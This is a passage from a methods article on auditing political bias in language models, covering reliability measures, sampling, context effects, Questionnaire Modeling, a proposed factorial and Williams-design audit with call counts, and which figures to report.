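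A standard measure of reliability also fails when there is only one respondent. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in answers that comes from lasting differences between respondents:

ICC = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports the ICC for models that imitate many different survey respondents. In an audit of a model's own lean, V_between is zero, so the ICC is zero no matter how steady the answers are. It is more useful to report the standard deviation across identical runs and, separately, the variation across rewordings.

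The auditor should repeat runs under every condition, because the variation between runs can depend on the asker. When Törnberg and Schimmel repeated runs with the same model, question and asker, the distance from Democrats' answers had an average standard deviation of 0.021. With the conservative cue, the average was 0.034.

Software can also process identical prompts differently. Kang found that a model's sampled answers matched its measured probabilities when the software handled one prompt at a time, but not when it handled larger batches. The mismatch occurred on a later version of the software, and Kang's conclusions held when the affected checks were rerun one prompt at a time. Audits should still record batch size.

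Sampling needs the largest change. A poll's margin of error assumes that the respondents are a random sample of a population, but drawing more answers from one model only gives a more precise estimate of that model's output. An auditor is usually less sure whether the score would hold for other statements and contexts. Resampling the statements, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues did, gives an interval that reflects part of this uncertainty. For contexts, the closest equivalent to randomly sampling voters is randomly sampling real political conversations. A developer could do this from its own records, but an outside auditor has to choose contexts and publish the list.

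Adding more models does not create a population of independent respondents either. Vega-Barbas and colleagues measured how many distinct interpretations their 16 models produced, on a scale from 1 (all texts the same) to 16 (nothing in common). The average was 1.69, compared with 1.43 for repeated runs of a single model. These were clinical texts in Spanish, and political answers may vary more, but an average over 16 models still shouldn't be reported with the margin of error of 16 independent respondents.

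### Fatigue and long contexts

People become careless in long questionnaires, so survey designers keep them short, put important questions early, or give each respondent only some of the questions. These remedies have no clear counterpart for models, which do not tire. In Temkit's experiment with 12 models, 50 earlier turns shifted the answers about as much as five did.

One of Haller and colleagues' results resembles fatigue. After 60 answered questions, the base version of OLMo, a small open model, gave the answer "no" to everything, much as a bored respondent might keep ticking the same box, but it did not do this when the context was shorter. The cause could be an older model's difficulty with long text, and a break would not help.

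Haller and colleagues also tested shuffling and removing the earlier questions. Removing them seemed to change the results more, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was the shorter context or the loss of particular questions. An auditor could separate the two by placing 0, 20 or 60 non-political questions and answers at the start and keeping everything after them the same.

### What only a model allows

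In a split-ballot experiment like Pew Research Center's, with 500 people in each group and support near 50 percent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 percentage points. An auditor can give both versions of the question to the same model, and if the auditor can read the token probabilities, the difference between the two prompts has no sampling error.

An auditor can measure an order effect on a single model by asking question A and then B, then starting again and asking B first. Surveys of people have to compare two groups, because a person who has answered A can't go on to answer B as if A had never come up. With Kang's forced branching, the auditor can also enter either answer to A, including one that the model would almost never give.

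These comparisons are exact only for the text and model version the auditor used. They also require a complete reset, and the reset is incomplete if a chat product inserts notes about earlier conversations.

### Human survey answers as context

Haller and colleagues propose a different way to make a political score more stable, which they call Questionnaire Modeling. The model receives one person's answers to 60 political questions and predicts that person's answer to another. The researchers repeat this for many people and calculate

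bias = average predicted probability of "yes" − share of people who said "yes".

The respondents were 192 members of the Swiss parliament who had completed the Smartvote questionnaire. The seven target statements were about values, such as whether it is best for a child when one parent stays home full-time. Each politician's answers may move the prediction left or right, but the average covers all the politicians.

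To test stability, the researchers wrote 50 paraphrases of each target question and measured how much the bias score varied between them. They compared this variation with the variation when the question was asked alone and when the 60 answers in the context were random. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points for the instruction-tuned models, so lower numbers mean more stable scores.

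| Model | Question alone | Random answers as context | Real answers as context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
| OLMo 7B | 37.4 | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |

Example answers from real people made every model more stable, but random answers worked about as well for three of the five. For those three, the examples seem to help mainly by showing what kind of answer to give. Only the two larger Llama models were much more stable with real answers than with random ones.

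A score can be stable without being meaningful. The base version of OLMo had the lowest variation, at 1.9 points, because it always answered "no". Its predictions differed from the politicians' answers by an average of 50.8 points.

The method also measures something different from a single-prompt audit. Suppose half of the politicians agree with a right-wing statement and a model always disagrees when asked on its own. If the model correctly predicts each politician's answer from their other 60 answers, its bias score is zero, although a single-prompt audit would place it firmly on the left on that question. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a low score may still be biased when prompted without context. They argue that bias should mean failing to adjust to the context, and that a single "inherent" bias may not exist.

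That definition mixes political bias with poor prediction. Across models and questions, accuracy and the size of the bias score correlated at −0.63, so a weak model can look biased because it makes more mistakes. When the researchers sorted the results into liberal and conservative, only GPT-3.5 leaned mostly one way, toward liberal. They conclude that the scores may not generalize to political bias as a whole.

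Questionnaire Modeling is most useful for comparing a model before and after instruction training, because base models often don't answer "yes" or "no" without examples. Llama 3.1 70B overestimated agreement with the statement about stay-at-home parents by 21.0 points before this training and underestimated it by 26.5 points afterward. An audit could include such a comparison alongside the default score, but not in place of it.

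### A worked audit

The following audit of the 62 Political Compass statements is a proposal. Researchers have tested most of its parts separately, but no published audit appears to combine them.

The auditor uses two option orders and five askers: no stated asker, a progressive Democrat, a conservative Republican, a university researcher, and a retiree who doesn't mention a survey. The auditor also uses four histories: no earlier conversation, a chat about cooking, and two conversations in which a user gives left-wing or right-wing views on one issue. The cooking chat shows whether an earlier conversation changes the answers even when it isn't political, a control that Timoneda's experiment lacked. The auditor writes the model's replies in these histories in advance, so that within each history every statement follows the same text.

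In single-item mode, each statement goes into a new copy of the conversation. With five draws per combination, the audit needs

62 statements × 2 option orders × 5 askers × 4 histories × 5 draws = 12,400 calls.

At 1,000 tokens each, the three conversations add 9.3 million input tokens, although caching identical prompt openings can reduce the computation.

A partial factorial design reduces the number of calls by running only some combinations. Debevc and colleagues, for example, ran only 300 of 134,400 possible combinations for each model and persona. The table compares three ways to shrink the audit.

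| Design | Combinations of asker, history and option order | Draws | Calls | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full crossing | 40 | 5 | 12,400 | Nothing within these factors |
| One option order per statement for each asker and history | 20 | 5 | 6,200 | Option-order effects specific to one asker and history |
| One change at a time | 16 | 5 | 4,960 | How askers and histories combine |
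| Full crossing with fewer draws | 40 | 2 | 4,960 | Precision about random variation |

In the 6,200-call design, half the statements list the options in the original order and half in reverse, and the halves swap between neighboring combinations of asker and history. Each half should contain a similar mix of left-wing and right-wing statements. The auditor can still estimate the average effect of option order. But if reversing the options matters only for, say, a conservative asker after the cooking chat, the design can't separate this from an effect of that combination itself.

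Changing one factor at a time saves another 1,240 calls, but the saving isn't worth it. This approach measures each asker's shift only in a fresh conversation, with 620 calls per asker, while the 6,200-call design uses 1,240 calls per asker across all four histories. It also assumes that the effects of askers and histories add up. Fu and colleagues' experiment with news comments suggests that they don't, since identity and opinion together moved every model less than the sum of their separate effects.

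If a model nearly always gives the same answer, it makes more sense to cut repeated draws than combinations. Two draws under all 40 combinations take the same 4,960 calls and keep every comparison. Studies with few questions need more repetition. Timoneda raised the number of conversations per condition from 3 to 50 before the main analysis.

An auditor who suspects one particular interaction can cross just the two factors involved. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* used four conditions, with a person's political self-placement included or omitted and the options shown normally or inverted. The study repeated the test with data from Chile, France and Brazil.

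None of these single-item designs measures question order. For that, the auditor needs sequential mode and a Williams design, which E. J. Williams described in 1949. It arranges an even number of items so that each appears once in every position and directly follows every other item exactly once. With four statements, the sequences are ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. For any even number n, the first sequence is

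1, 2, n, 3, n − 1, 4, …

and each later sequence adds 1 to every number, with 1 following n. An odd number of items needs twice as many sequences as items.

For the Political Compass, this gives 62 sequences, which require 62 × 62 = 3,844 calls. Across these sequences, each of the 62 × 61 = 3,782 ordered pairs of statements appears back to back exactly once. If the auditor drew 62 orders at random instead, about 36 percent of the ordered pairs would never appear back to back.

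Each call also contains the conversation so far, so asking the 62 statements in sequence takes about 31 times as many input tokens for statements and answers as asking them separately. Running the design under all 40 combinations would take 153,760 calls. A practical compromise is to run it in both option orders, but only without a cue or history, which takes 7,688 calls. Another 20 runs in one fixed order add 1,240 calls and measure how much the score varies when the order doesn't change.

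With one observation per pair, the auditor can estimate how a statement affects the 61 others on average, but not how it affects a particular one. The design also doesn't balance the influence of statements further back. The auditor could measure every pair directly by forcing each of the four possible answers to one statement before asking another. That takes 62 + 3,782 × 4 = 15,190 readings of the model's probabilities and leaves out the rest of the questionnaire.

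Vega-Barbas and colleagues used a Williams design with language models, but to order answer options. Each prompt listed ten schools of therapy. For each case, they used ten orders to balance the schools' positions and repeated each order three times. Using the design to order political statements is still a proposal.

### Which figures to report

The example below uses Törnberg and Schimmel's scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right). All the results are hypothetical.

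| Figure | How to calculate it | Hypothetical result |
|---|---|---|
| Default score | Average with no stated asker and no history, over both option orders | −1.10 |
| Spread over contexts | Standard deviation and range of the 20 averages for each asker and history | 0.45, from −1.42 to +0.20 |
| Shift per cue | Average change from no stated asker, over the same statements and histories | Conservative +1.00, progressive −0.12, retiree +0.05, researcher 0.00 |
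| Refusals by condition | Share of replies without a position, for each asker and history | 3 to 24 percent |
| Saturation check | Share of probability readings in which one option exceeds 99 percent | 81 percent |

An audit that reported only the default score of −1.10 would miss the only context in which the model's average is right of zero, when a conservative asks after a right-wing conversation. The standard deviation weights every context equally, so it describes how much scores vary across the auditor's list of contexts rather than for typical users.

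Each shift also needs a confidence interval. Because the statements are the same with and without the cue, the auditor can calculate the change for each statement and base the interval on how much these changes vary. If the changes across the 62 statements have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the average shift is 1/√62, or about 0.13 points. Drawing more responses per statement would hardly reduce this error if most of the variation comes from real differences between statements.

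Audits need to report refusals separately because leaving them out can change the apparent effect of a cue. In Kim and Cho's wording test, the Korean model EXAONE failed to give a valid set of answers for 13 to 15 percent of the simulated people. The new wording seemed to raise short-form video use by 28 points, but the true change could be from 11 to 39 points, depending on the missing answers.

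The auditor should count broken replies separately from refusals. Vega-Barbas and colleagues found that 78 of 7,160 replies were unusable, for example because they repeated a single character or were in the wrong language. Removing these replies, about 1 percent of the total, cut the unexplained variance in their main measure by 92 percent. They chose the exclusion rules after seeing some extreme results, though the rules did not depend on which model wrote a reply or how unusual its score was. An auditor can set such rules in advance.

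The saturation check is difficult for models whose providers hide the token probabilities. A model that gives one answer 90 percent of the time will give it in all five draws 59 percent of the time, so five identical answers are weak evidence of saturation. An auditor would need about 300 identical draws to show with 95 percent confidence that an answer has a probability above 99 percent. With only five draws, the auditor should report how often all five agreed and leave saturation undetermined.
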